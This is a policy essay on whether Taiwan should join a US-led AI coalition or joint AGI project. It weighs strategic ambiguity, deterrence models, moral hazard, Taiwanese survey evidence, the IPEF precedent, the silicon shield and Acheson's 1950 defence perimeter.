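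Haass and Sacks do not think an American pledge to defend Taiwan would make it reckless. In *The Taiwan Triangle*, Haass distinguishes a *war of choice*, which China could decide not to fight, from a *war of necessity*, which many on the mainland would believe they had to fight if Taiwan declared independence. He thinks American policy should deter a war of choice and avoid giving China cause for a war of necessity. Sacks expects China would attack if Taiwan declared independence or sought a seat at the United Nations, whatever Washington had promised and however unready Chinese forces were. He argues that Taiwanese voters know this, so an American pledge would not tempt them to support either step.

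In the model's terms, Sacks disputes the payoff of 20 that Taipei gets from a declaration that the United States defends. Even with American help, the declaration would bring a war fought on and around the island. If Taipei valued that outcome at −10, no value of *p* would make a declaration worthwhile, and Washington would not need to deter Taiwan from making one.

Matthew Turpin, a former National Security Council official whose case for clarity Brookings published in 2026, puts more weight on American politics. He argues that Chinese leaders must believe both that the United States could stop an attack and that it would accept the losses involved. Military deployments help persuade them only of the first. A president who won't say whether he would fight also never explains to Americans why they should, and Turpin thinks authoritarian governments readily see such silence as weakness. He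 would keep the one-China policy, and he describes clarity and ambiguity as ends of a spectrum, which leaves room for a conditional pledge.

A pledge would need more detail than its supporters usually give. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, Washington would have to define which events would trigger a response, especially for a blockade or pressure short of war, and what that response would be. It would also have to attach conditions, such as reforms to Taiwan's defences.

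None of these writers bases the case for clarity on AI projects, so its implications for membership have to be inferred. If Washington had already promised to resist an unprovoked attack, *p* for such an attack would be close to 1, and an AI agreement could add almost nothing to it. Membership would affect Beijing's expectations most under ambiguity, when people are searching for clues. It would be a poor substitute for a pledge, because Beijing still wouldn't know what the United States would do about a blockade. It could still help with the task that Turpin thinks presidents have neglected, since voters can follow the argument that "they make the chips our AI runs on."

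Sacks has also proposed "linked escalation" in a 2026 policy brief, which Hass, Blanchette and colleagues summarise in *Cross-Strait crossroads*. The more China pressed Taiwan by means short of war, the more the United States would do to offset the pressure. Inviting Taiwan to join an AI coalition could be one of those steps. That would give Beijing a reason for restraint, but only until Washington issued the invitation.

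### Pairing threats with assurances

Glaser, Weiss and Christensen argue in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, November 2023) that Washington has focused too much on making its threats believable. They argue that a threat works only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. If Beijing came to believe that holding back would mean giving up any chance of unification, it would have little to lose by attacking, however strong the forces against it. They add that power makes this problem worse, because a country strong enough to carry out a threat is also better able to break its word afterwards.

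They are concerned with the value of waiting in the model. They also think that *p* is already high, since Beijing has long expected the United States to intervene. On that view, Chinese leaders learned little from Biden's promises to defend Taiwan, but came to suspect that Washington wanted to restore its old alliance with Taipei.

Glaser and colleagues want the United States to maintain its forces and keep arming Taiwan, but also to say plainly that it would accept any settlement reached peacefully and with the consent of Taiwan's people. They also want officials to stop calling Taiwan a country or an ally, and to stop implying that it is a strategic asset essential to American security. They do not regard such assurances as concessions, because Washington gives up nothing by making them unless it intended to break them.

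The principle that deterrence needs both threats and assurances is not very controversial. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024), a reply to the article, agrees with it. Which American actions undermine the assurances is a harder question, and the answers differ in ways that matter for AI.

Stanford APARC's *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan* argues that the United States is unlikely ever to build enough military power to stop a war that Xi thought necessary, and that reassuring him would mean "moving away from attempts to create international space for Taiwan". Taiwan's foreign ministry welcomed Taiwan's part in Pax Silica in almost those terms, so this advice counts directly against membership.

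The political scientist Kharis Templeman offers a narrower test in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*. He objects to high-profile acts that are purely symbolic, such as visits by senior officials, because they make Beijing doubt that Washington would accept peaceful unification. He favours arms sales, military training and high-tech cooperation, which either make coercion harder or strengthen confidence within Taiwan. By his standard, joint work on chips and AI is useful, but a signing ceremony is a risk, especially if there is little work behind it.

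The argument for assurances supports admitting Taiwan quietly through AIT and TECRO, under a name such as "Chinese Taipei", with a statement that American policy on a peaceful settlement had not changed. The best reason to admit Taiwan is that allied AI cannot do without its factories, and Vice President Hsiao has made that case to American audiences. But if American officials repeat it, they undermine the assurance, because they are describing Taiwan as a strategic asset that the United States cannot let unify with China on any terms. They could reduce the damage by talking about supply chains and saying nothing about who should govern the island.

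Glaser does not object to coalitions. In a later brief, which Hass and colleagues summarise, she urges Washington to organise a group of countries that would discourage Beijing from using force and encourage a peaceful resolution. She also expects the group's members to be better protected against Chinese economic coercion. An AI coalition could provide some of that protection, although its members would be joining for other reasons and might not want to provide it.

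### The case for keeping ambiguity

In *Target Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, Goldstein (2025) calls clarity a potentially catastrophic mistake. He describes three ways an American pledge to defend Taiwan could lead to war. Taipei might grow bolder and even declare independence. Washington might station larger forces on the island to make the pledge believable, and China might attack in response. Or Beijing might conclude that the United States had closed off peaceful unification.

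He also relays an argument by the political scientists Peter Harris and Jared McKinney that a pledge would not be credible anyway, because Taiwan is close to China and matters more to Beijing than to Washington. The usual way to make a distant promise believable is to put troops in harm's way, but doing so could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Goldstein wants to keep Beijing uncertain about what the United States would do, yet he also argues that it should not fight for Taiwan and that more people in Washington should understand it has no commitment to do so. If they came to share his view, Beijing would hear of it and have less to fear, which would reduce the uncertainty he wants to keep.

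Templeman defends a degree of ambiguity without running into this difficulty. He sees the two governments as in a long bargaining contest in which neither gains by revealing its bottom line. Uncertainty is uncomfortable, but he thinks it is better than either a formal guarantee or an open refusal to fight. He expects Beijing to read a guarantee as permanently ruling out unification, which would probably provoke the attack the guarantee was meant to prevent. A refusal would damage morale in Taiwan and lead Beijing to press harder for a political takeover.

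Goldstein's three routes are a fair test of membership, though he does not apply them to it. Signing a declaration might encourage Taipei slightly. It would bring no American forces to the island, whereas a jointly owned computing centre might need guarding. A supply-chain coalition probably would not convince Beijing that unification had been closed off, since Taiwan's places in the World Trade Organization and APEC have not. A seat in a permanent AGI body that excluded China would be more likely to do so.

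Goldstein also lists controlling AI among the problems that Washington and Beijing have to solve together. China broke off climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so it might break off talks on AI safety if the United States admitted Taiwan to an AI project. Losing those talks would be harmful even if the risk of war did not change.

### The case for reducing American exposure

In her chapter of the collection by Hass and colleagues, Jennifer Kavanagh, also of Defense Priorities, proposes that the United States instead end ambiguity by saying definitively that it would not send forces to fight for Taiwan. A war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and might turn nuclear. She thinks Washington would be wrong to run that risk because Taiwan matters to the United States but is not vital to it.

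She accepts that losing access to Taiwan's advanced semiconductors would hurt, but Americans own much of the design software and intellectual property behind them, and industry estimates suggest that the United States could make about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032. China also depends on TSMC for now, which gives it a reason to delay. She advises using that time to move production elsewhere.

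In the model, Kavanagh's policy takes *p* close to 0, and Beijing attacks. To avoid that result, she has to lower the 30 that Beijing gains from an attack the United States does not oppose. Such an attack would still meet Taiwan's own missiles, mines and drones. If those defences turned the gain into a loss of 5, Beijing would do better to wait, even with no chance of American intervention. Kavanagh hopes for something like this but does not rely on it. She doubts that Taiwan is ready to spend what it would take, and accepts that China might take the island by force, which she thinks the United States could survive.

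Many specialists find that conclusion hard to accept. Hass and colleagues report an objection from the workshops behind the collection that if Taiwan is not worth risking war with a nuclear power, the same reasoning might apply to other places along China's coast. On this view, anyone who makes the argument should say where the United States would draw its line.

Kavanagh's proposal separates cooperation from defence more sharply than any other. She would have the United States keep selling arms to Taiwan and possibly offer intelligence, logistics and help with infrastructure. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* similarly proposes ruling out American intervention while increasing other kinds of support. A government that followed this advice could sign an AI agreement with Taiwan while saying openly that it would not fight for the island.

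The terms of Taiwan's membership would have to be set carefully. Kavanagh wants to bring home the roughly 500 American military trainers now in Taiwan, because casualties among them could pull the United States into a war. By the same reasoning, she would presumably oppose putting project staff or government-owned computers there. The evidence on tripwires suggests she overrates this danger, but removing even a small risk fits her aim. She also suggests Washington could offer to say it "opposes" Taiwan's independence in return for serious talks between Beijing and Taipei. Admitting Taiwan to a coalition of governments at the same time would send Beijing a confusing message.

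### Would protection make Taiwan take more risks?

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. In an alliance, a protected government might provoke its enemy or spend too little on its own defence. Both worries come up whenever someone proposes a firmer American commitment to Taiwan.

American policy on Taiwan inspired the main study of the problem, *Constructing International Security*, in which Benson asks why governments make some commitments firm and others vague. He concedes that vague promises have a bad reputation. In July 1914 the British foreign minister refused to promise Germany British neutrality or to give France and Russia firm guarantees, and many people have blamed him for the war that followed. But Benson finds that a vague promise is sometimes the best choice, because it leaves some of the risk with the ally, who then has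 less reason to behave aggressively. Whether vagueness is best depends partly on how well the protector can see who is causing a crisis, and on how strong the protector is compared with the others.

If Washington could always tell whether an attack on Taiwan was provoked, it could promise to help only against unprovoked attacks and would not need to be vague. Ambiguity is more useful when responsibility for a war would be hard to assign.

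Moral hazard can also help to keep the peace. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show that an aggressor may hold back because an ally's resources make the target more willing to fight. Emboldening Taiwan therefore makes war more likely if it makes Taiwan bolder about declaring independence, but less likely if it makes Taiwan bolder about resisting invasion.

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that American protection leads Taiwan to do less for its own defence. Taiwanese who expect American help are more willing to support costly defence measures. This makes sense if Taiwanese and American efforts depend on each other, because holding out for weeks is worth the sacrifice only if help is coming. Hass and colleagues warn of a downward spiral in which doubts about the United States weaken Taiwan's defences, and weaker defences make American help less likely. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May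 Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other.

Membership of an AI project might therefore help Taiwan's defence a little by showing that the United States still values the island. Membership would not help much if voters thought Taiwan had received it in exchange for moving chip factories to Arizona.

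### Evidence from surveys in Taiwan

War on the Rocks points out that the United States has never formally adopted a policy of clarity, so nobody can test how one would affect Beijing. Researchers can still measure the effect on opinion in Taiwan by describing different American policies to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

One such experiment gives mixed support to the fear that a clearer American commitment would embolden Taiwan. IntelliNews' *Taiwanese prefer peace over outright independence, study shows* reports that when the researchers described Chinese military pressure short of war, a clearer commitment raised support for formal independence and a signal of abandonment lowered it. When they described an actual attack, support for independence was higher under American ambiguity than under either a pledge to defend Taiwan or a declaration of non-intervention.

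The first result is more relevant to membership, because Taiwan would be joining an AI project while under pressure, not under attack. It suggests a real risk of emboldening Taiwan. But the experiment tested explicit commitments to Taiwan's security, and a declaration about supply chains is a much weaker signal. People who tell a pollster they favour independence also may not elect a government that will declare it.

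Templeman reports that about 70 per cent of Taiwanese would support independence if it did not lead to war with China, but in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, only 16 per cent wanted Taiwan to move towards independence even at the risk of war. The surveys asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the gap supports Sacks's view that fear of war restrains Taiwanese voters more than doubt about American help does. Goldstein expects a more separate identity among the young to push Taiwan's leaders further towards independence, but Templeman finds that the youngest adults have recently become less supportive of independence than older people.

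Sacks's argument is weaker for smaller steps. President Chen Shui-bian held a referendum in 2008 on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan, without an American pledge. A politician who felt sure of American support might try more such moves, each well short of declaring independence. So AI membership could embolden Taipei without bringing it near the threshold in the model.

Polls about American intervention are difficult to compare because "help" can mean weapons, sanctions or soldiers. *Would Taiwan Fight China Without U.S. Support?*, in The National Interest, cites a 2017 survey in which 40.5 per cent of respondents believed the United States would come to Taiwan's assistance in a war. In more recent Taiwanese polls specifically about troops, opinion has been split roughly in half for five years. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs finds that Taiwanese expect the United States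 to provide aid in a crisis, but that aid need not include soldiers.

American statements do seem to affect opinion in Taiwan. *The Risks of Ambiguity*, from the Network for Strategic Analysis, describes a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents said that a public commitment by an American president made it more likely that the United States would defend them, even though the White House had played down Biden's remarks each time. This result is hard to reconcile with the steady split in the polls about troops, unless people overstate how much a single event changes their minds or the effect fades quickly.

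The same research shows why a simple correlation doesn't prove that expecting US help emboldens Taiwanese. Those who trust the United States to help are more likely to support independence, but they are also more likely to identify as Taiwanese and to vote for the Democratic Progressive Party, and those loyalties could explain both attitudes.

Answers about willingness to fight also depend on the question's wording. Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* reports that fewer people say they are willing when the question adds "at all costs", and that the drop is larger among the young. It cautions against treating any single measure as definitive, but also says that beliefs about American credibility help shape people's resolve. It would be unwise for Beijing to plan an invasion, or for Washington to decide on Taiwan's membership, based on any one of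 these numbers.

In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs polls, 35 per cent of Americans thought that Taiwan should move towards independence even if that risked a war with China, more than twice the share in Taiwan. Debates about moral hazard usually assume that Washington has to restrain Taipei, but if Taiwan joined an AI coalition, some of the people most eager to treat its membership as a step towards statehood, or as a promise of defence, might be in the United States.

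## What would leaving Taiwan out change?

Leaving Taiwan out of an AI project would give Beijing no signature to protest and Taipei no document to mistake for a promise, which makes it look like the cautious choice. The United States would still depend on Taiwan's chips, however, and governments can draw conclusions from Taiwan's absence as well as its presence. MacAskill recommends leaving Taiwan out of the founding group of his AGI project, and the Biden administration left it out of an economic framework in 2022.

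### MacAskill's reason

MacAskill explains in one sentence that he would leave Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. He is worried about a race. Forethought's note compares a US-led coalition with a project run by the United Nations and lists as a drawback that the coalition is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". MacAskill does not argue that a founding seat would commit the United States to defend Taiwan.

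In a footnote, MacAskill adds that if Taiwan invested later, it might get its shares at a discount in exchange for providing chip factories. It is unclear who would receive the discount, because the factories belong to TSMC and other companies, while only governments would have votes.

Let *B* be the benefit of having China in the project, *d* the increase in the chance that China joins if Taiwan is not a founder, and *C* the harm from leaving Taiwan out. Leaving Taiwan out is worthwhile if *dB* > *C*. MacAskill gives good reasons to think *B* is large, but he does not estimate *d*.

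Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join a project that Taiwan had helped to found. If so, *d* is the chance that China would join without Taiwan among the founders, and the project's other terms keep that chance low. China would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission, accept an American majority and host none of the data centres. Leaving Taiwan out is probably necessary for Chinese membership but far from sufficient, because it could change the decision only of a Chinese government that was willing to accept those terms.

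Taiwan's right to apply later makes the concession to Beijing smaller. Under the proposed voting rules, Beijing would gain a delay but could not keep Taiwan out. But Beijing has accepted a similar arrangement before. China and Taiwan joined APEC together in 1991. In 1992 the members of the WTO's predecessor agreed to deal with China's application before Taiwan's, and China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, three weeks before Taiwan. In both cases Taiwan used a name that did not imply statehood and did not enter before China.

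Taiwan could therefore apply later without undoing the concession if the founders promise to admit China first or at the same time. MacAskill does not propose an order of admission. If the founders made that promise, Beijing could keep Taiwan out indefinitely by not joining. The founders could prevent this by setting a deadline after which Taiwan could join regardless, but Beijing would then value the promise less.

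### The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework

President Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) in Tokyo on 23 May 2022 with 12 other countries, and Fiji joined three days later. It covered trade rules, supply chains, clean energy, and tax and corruption, but offered no tariff cuts. Taiwan wanted to join, and 250 members of Congress called for its inclusion, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch*.

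Some of those supporters had reasons beyond trade. In March, 200 members of the House wrote that including Taiwan would "send a clear signal" of American support, the Taipei Times reported. The Wilson Center's *The High Price of Neglecting Taiwan in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* argued that an invitation would help defend Taiwan's "sovereignty and security". IPEF's text had nothing to do with defence, but before the framework existed, people in Washington were ready to treat membership as a sign of support for Taiwan's security.

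American Action Forum's *White House's New Initiative With Taiwan Falls Short* notes that the administration never explicitly said why it left Taiwan out of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, came closest to explaining it in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on the Launch of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* (2022). He said that dealing with Taiwan separately was the best way both to deepen that relationship and to carry the framework forward "with this diverse range of countries".

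Outside analysts were blunter. CSIS says Washington left Taiwan out to secure South and Southeast Asian countries that were reluctant to antagonise Beijing. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Biden's Blueprint for Economic Engagement in the Indo-Pacific* says other governments would have opted out for fear of China's reaction. Two Taiwanese analysts thought Washington wanted to avoid the appearance of an anti-China coalition, which might have kept others away, according to the Taipei Times (2022). These explanations agree and fit Sullivan's hint, but they describe the reluctant governments only as a group, so it is unclear whether any of them threatened to stay out.

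The partners also gained a say over later members. Sullivan told reporters that the United States would "not dictate" who came in. The *Agreement on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity*, which the partners signed in 2024 and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, lets a "State or separate customs territory" join if it is already party to one of the framework's other agreements and the existing parties consent. The wording would fit Taiwan, which is called a separate customs territory in the WTO. But the framework's council decides by consensus, so one nervous government could block an application.

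In 2022 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that nothing ruled Taiwan out. More than two years later Taiwan was still outside, according to Hsu's *The IPEF Supply Chain Agreement on De-risking Supply Chain Disruptions*. When every member has to agree, a delay can easily become permanent. MacAskill's design is better for Taiwan in this respect, because the members would need a large majority to keep an applicant out. Pax Silica has no published admission procedure, so Washington could probably issue an invitation on its own, though that would be unwise if others then left.

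India, Singapore and the Philippines belong to both IPEF and Pax Silica, and they have the same reasons to be careful about Beijing as they did in 2022. Taiwan's presence has not driven them away so far. Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration at a summit that Taiwan attended as a guest. But nobody has publicly asked these governments whether they would accept Taiwan as a fellow signatory.

### Did Taiwan's absence soften China's response?

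China attacked the framework even though it left out Taiwan. On 22 May 2022 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said there should be a "big question mark" over the plan. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *Wang Yi* (2022), he warned against economic decoupling and an "Asia-Pacific version of NATO" but did not mention Taiwan. A week later in Fiji, according to Zhao's *Wang says US plan goes against basic law of economy* (2022), he asked how a framework that deliberately left out China could be inclusive, a complaint that leaving out Taiwan did not address.

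China's commerce ministry was less hostile, saying that regional initiatives should be open and inclusive and should promote development, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry responds to U.S.-launched IPEF* (2022). The foreign ministry criticized the framework again the next day, calling it "a tool to coerce regional countries" in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 25, 2022* (2022).

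Washington kept Taiwan out of the framework, but China still warned it about its separate economic talks with the island. On launch day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, about Sullivan's plan to deepen economic ties with Taiwan, including on semiconductors. Wang replied that recent American moves on Taiwan were "no different from playing with fire" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 23, 2022*, 2022).

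However, IPEF is a poor test of Chinese restraint because Biden said on the same day that he would use force to defend Taiwan. The spokesman may have been responding to that remark as much as to Sullivan's plan. China's military also announced that it had held exercises around Taiwan that week. When a reporter asked whether they were related to Biden's comments, the spokesman answered by complaining about American "erroneous actions" on Taiwan, without mentioning the framework.

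Nobody can know how Beijing would have treated an IPEF that included Taiwan. It might have pressured the smaller members, as it did Lithuania. Without Taiwan, IPEF had a large membership, including India and seven Southeast Asian countries. That is a good argument for leaving Taiwan out of an AI coalition that needs such members. The argument is weaker for a joint project founded by nine rich countries, which are better able to withstand Chinese pressure, although Germany, Japan and South Korea all trade heavily with China.

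### The silicon shield

The United States has a reason to care what happens to Taiwan's factories whether or not Taiwan joins the project. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a newspaper article in 2000 and a book the following year. He argued that Taiwan's place in the electronics supply chain would make China hesitate to start a war that damaged its own economy. He also argued that the United States would intervene to protect its supply of electronics, much as it had fought over Kuwait in a region that supplied its oil. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

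Critics doubt that chips would protect Taiwan once a war began. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. If American forces could not save the factories, the chips would give Washington a much weaker reason to join a war than the strong one it has to prevent it. "Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. That might deter Beijing, but it would also remove part of Washington's reason to fight.

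Another objection is that Chinese leaders want Taiwan for political reasons and might accept a severe economic loss to get it. This weakens the theory's claim about Beijing's restraint but not its claim about the United States, which is the one relevant to a US commitment.

Moving production abroad could weaken the shield, but only slowly. TSMC's Arizona site produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the company still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the stage that joins chips into a working unit. At a forum in Taipei in June 2026, former National Security Council official David Feith rejected rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months, the Taipei Times reported. He expected the country to remain "immensely reliant" on the island for many years.

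Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told the same forum that Taiwan's chip industry was doing better than ever and that talk of the United States "hollowing out" the island was a political weapon. Feith wants both faster factory building in America and more defence spending in Taiwan, so he evidently thinks the spending would still be worthwhile. But if American dependence protects Taiwan, less dependence means less protection. It is unclear how much less, though the packaging bottleneck suggests the loss would be small for now.

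### How much could membership add to that stake?

If the United States already has an enormous interest in Taiwan's factories, a new AI project should make little difference to whether it defends Taiwan. This is roughly true, but only under a condition that we can find with a simple calculation.

Suppose a president intervenes if the American stake in Taiwan, *S*, is greater than the losses from the war. Beijing does not know how large the president will judge those losses to be. Its estimate follows a bell curve centered on about 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The chance of intervention is then the share of the curve below *S*. Suppose also that membership adds 5 to the stake. These numbers are only illustrative.

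| Existing stake | Chance of intervention without membership | Chance with membership | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 100 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 140 | 98% | 99% | 1 |

When the existing stake is 140, intervention is already nearly certain, so membership can hardly make it more likely. From 100 upwards, membership adds less as the existing stake grows. It also adds little when the stake is 60, because a small increase is not enough to justify war when the case for it is weak. Membership matters most when the decision is close. Strategic ambiguity depends on the decision looking fairly close, so someone who believes in ambiguity cannot dismiss membership just by pointing to the silicon shield. They would also have to believe that the shield is strong enough to settle the decision.

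An increase of 5 units is a high estimate, though. If 100 units represent the $2 trillion that losing Taiwan's technology industry would cost the United States, 5 units are $100 billion. A $20 billion computing centre would add 1 unit at most, which raises the chance of intervention by about 2 percentage points even in the middle row. A signature on a declaration adds no property to the stake and could affect the result only through the president's reputation.

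The same table suggests that if chipmaking moved abroad and the existing stake fell from 140 to 100, membership would add 10 percentage points to the chance of intervention instead of 1. But the chance without membership would fall from 98 per cent to 50. Taiwan would have more reason to want to join an AI project after losing its factories, and membership could replace only a fraction of the protection it had lost.

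### Acheson's defence perimeter

Exclusion could also do harm if Beijing took it as evidence that Washington would not fight. People usually cite Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech of 12 January 1950, which left Taiwan and South Korea outside an American "defensive perimeter" running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. If someone attacked countries beyond that line, Acheson said, their own people would have to resist first and then rely on "the commitments of the entire civilized world" under the UN Charter.

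North Korea invaded the South that June, and Republicans accused Acheson of giving the invasion a green light. The timing appears to support the accusation. Five days after the speech, Kim Il Sung told the Soviet ambassador that he wanted to discuss an invasion with Stalin, and on 30 January Stalin replied that he was ready to help. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), thought the speech had influenced Stalin's judgement of the risk.

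Other historians disagree. James Matray re-examined the speech in 2002 using Soviet documents and concluded that it had little if any effect on communist planning. Bruce Cumings found that the North Korean press had reported South Korea as *inside* the perimeter, in which case Pyongyang could not have taken the speech as an invitation. Little in Acheson's announcement was new, since General Douglas MacArthur had described nearly the same line to a journalist in March 1949.

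Stalin had plenty of other evidence. Most American troops had already left South Korea, and a week after the speech the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an aid bill for the country. A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim that spring also mentions the communist victory in China, the new Soviet alliance with Beijing, the Soviet atomic bomb and information that Americans were in no mood to intervene. The speech may have contributed to that impression of the American mood, but it is unlikely to have created it.

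Whether the omission encouraged an attack is disputed, but it did not predict American conduct. Within six months, the United States was fighting for South Korea and had sent its navy to protect Taiwan.

An AI project's membership list would be a much weaker signal than Acheson's line, which was explicitly about where the United States would fight. IPEF is a closer comparison. Sullivan confirmed Taiwan's exclusion on 22 May 2022 (Madhani and Boak 2022, *Taiwan left out of Biden's new Indo-Pacific pact*), and Biden promised to defend the island the next day. Chinese planners who had treated the exclusion as a sign of abandonment would then have had to revise that view.

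Taiwan's exclusion from the IPEF damaged Taipei's confidence in Washington. The Diplomat's *Why Was Taiwan Left Out of the US-Led IPEF?* (2022) describes widespread disappointment. The deputy foreign minister, Tien Chung-kwang, told legislators that Washington had shown Taiwan respect by disclosing the decision a day early, but admitted he had learned of it from the media. An opposition legislator asked whether relations with the United States were really "rock solid". Even Lo Chih-cheng, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, did not accept Tien's explanation. Washington limited the harm by announcing separate trade talks with Taiwan ten days after the launch.

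The way Taiwan was left out would matter more than its absence. It has been outside the Pax Silica Declaration since December 2025, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from another month without a signature. It would learn more from a public refusal after Taiwan had formally applied. The worst case would be Washington withdrawing an invitation as part of a bargain with Xi, particularly while the $14 billion arms package was still waiting for Trump's approval. The withdrawal would then fit a pattern that Beijing could already see, as Acheson's speech did. In the model of dual deterrence, it would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of US intervention and so reduce the margin by which Beijing is deterred.

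### A supplier with no vote

A project without Taiwan would still need Taiwanese chips, and its members would make decisions affecting the island in meetings where Taiwan could not object. The supply-chain council of IPEF, which does not include Taiwan, set up a semiconductor team in September 2024. Hsu warns that such work could undermine Taiwan's role in the industry, because members might steer trade and investment towards one another.

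MacAskill wants a joint AGI project to secure early access to chips, and also commitments from suppliers' governments outside the project not to sell to countries that break its rules, possibly including China. If Taiwan made that commitment from outside the project, it would be enforcing rules against its most dangerous neighbour without having helped to write them. Beijing would probably blame Taipei for the restrictions whether or not Taipei had a vote on them.

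If left out, Taiwan could still threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, which MacAskill lists among the ways other countries could make Washington share control of AGI. Taiwan could make that threat more credibly than most countries, but it depends on American arms, so its government would be reluctant to do so. A vote in the project would be safer to use, though it would give Taiwan little influence because the United States would keep its majority on ordinary decisions.

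The project could avoid the question of Taiwan's standing by dealing with TSMC alone. MacAskill suggests that governments commit in advance to buying very large numbers of chips, which would give the company the confidence to build more factories. A purchase contract would not require recognizing Taiwan as a state or giving it a seat in the project. But it also could not bind Taiwan's government, which writes the export rules and would have to approve stricter security at the plants. Even if Taiwan were not a member, the United States would still need to negotiate an agreement with Taipei on plant security, presumably through AIT and TECRO, and Beijing has objected to such agreements before.
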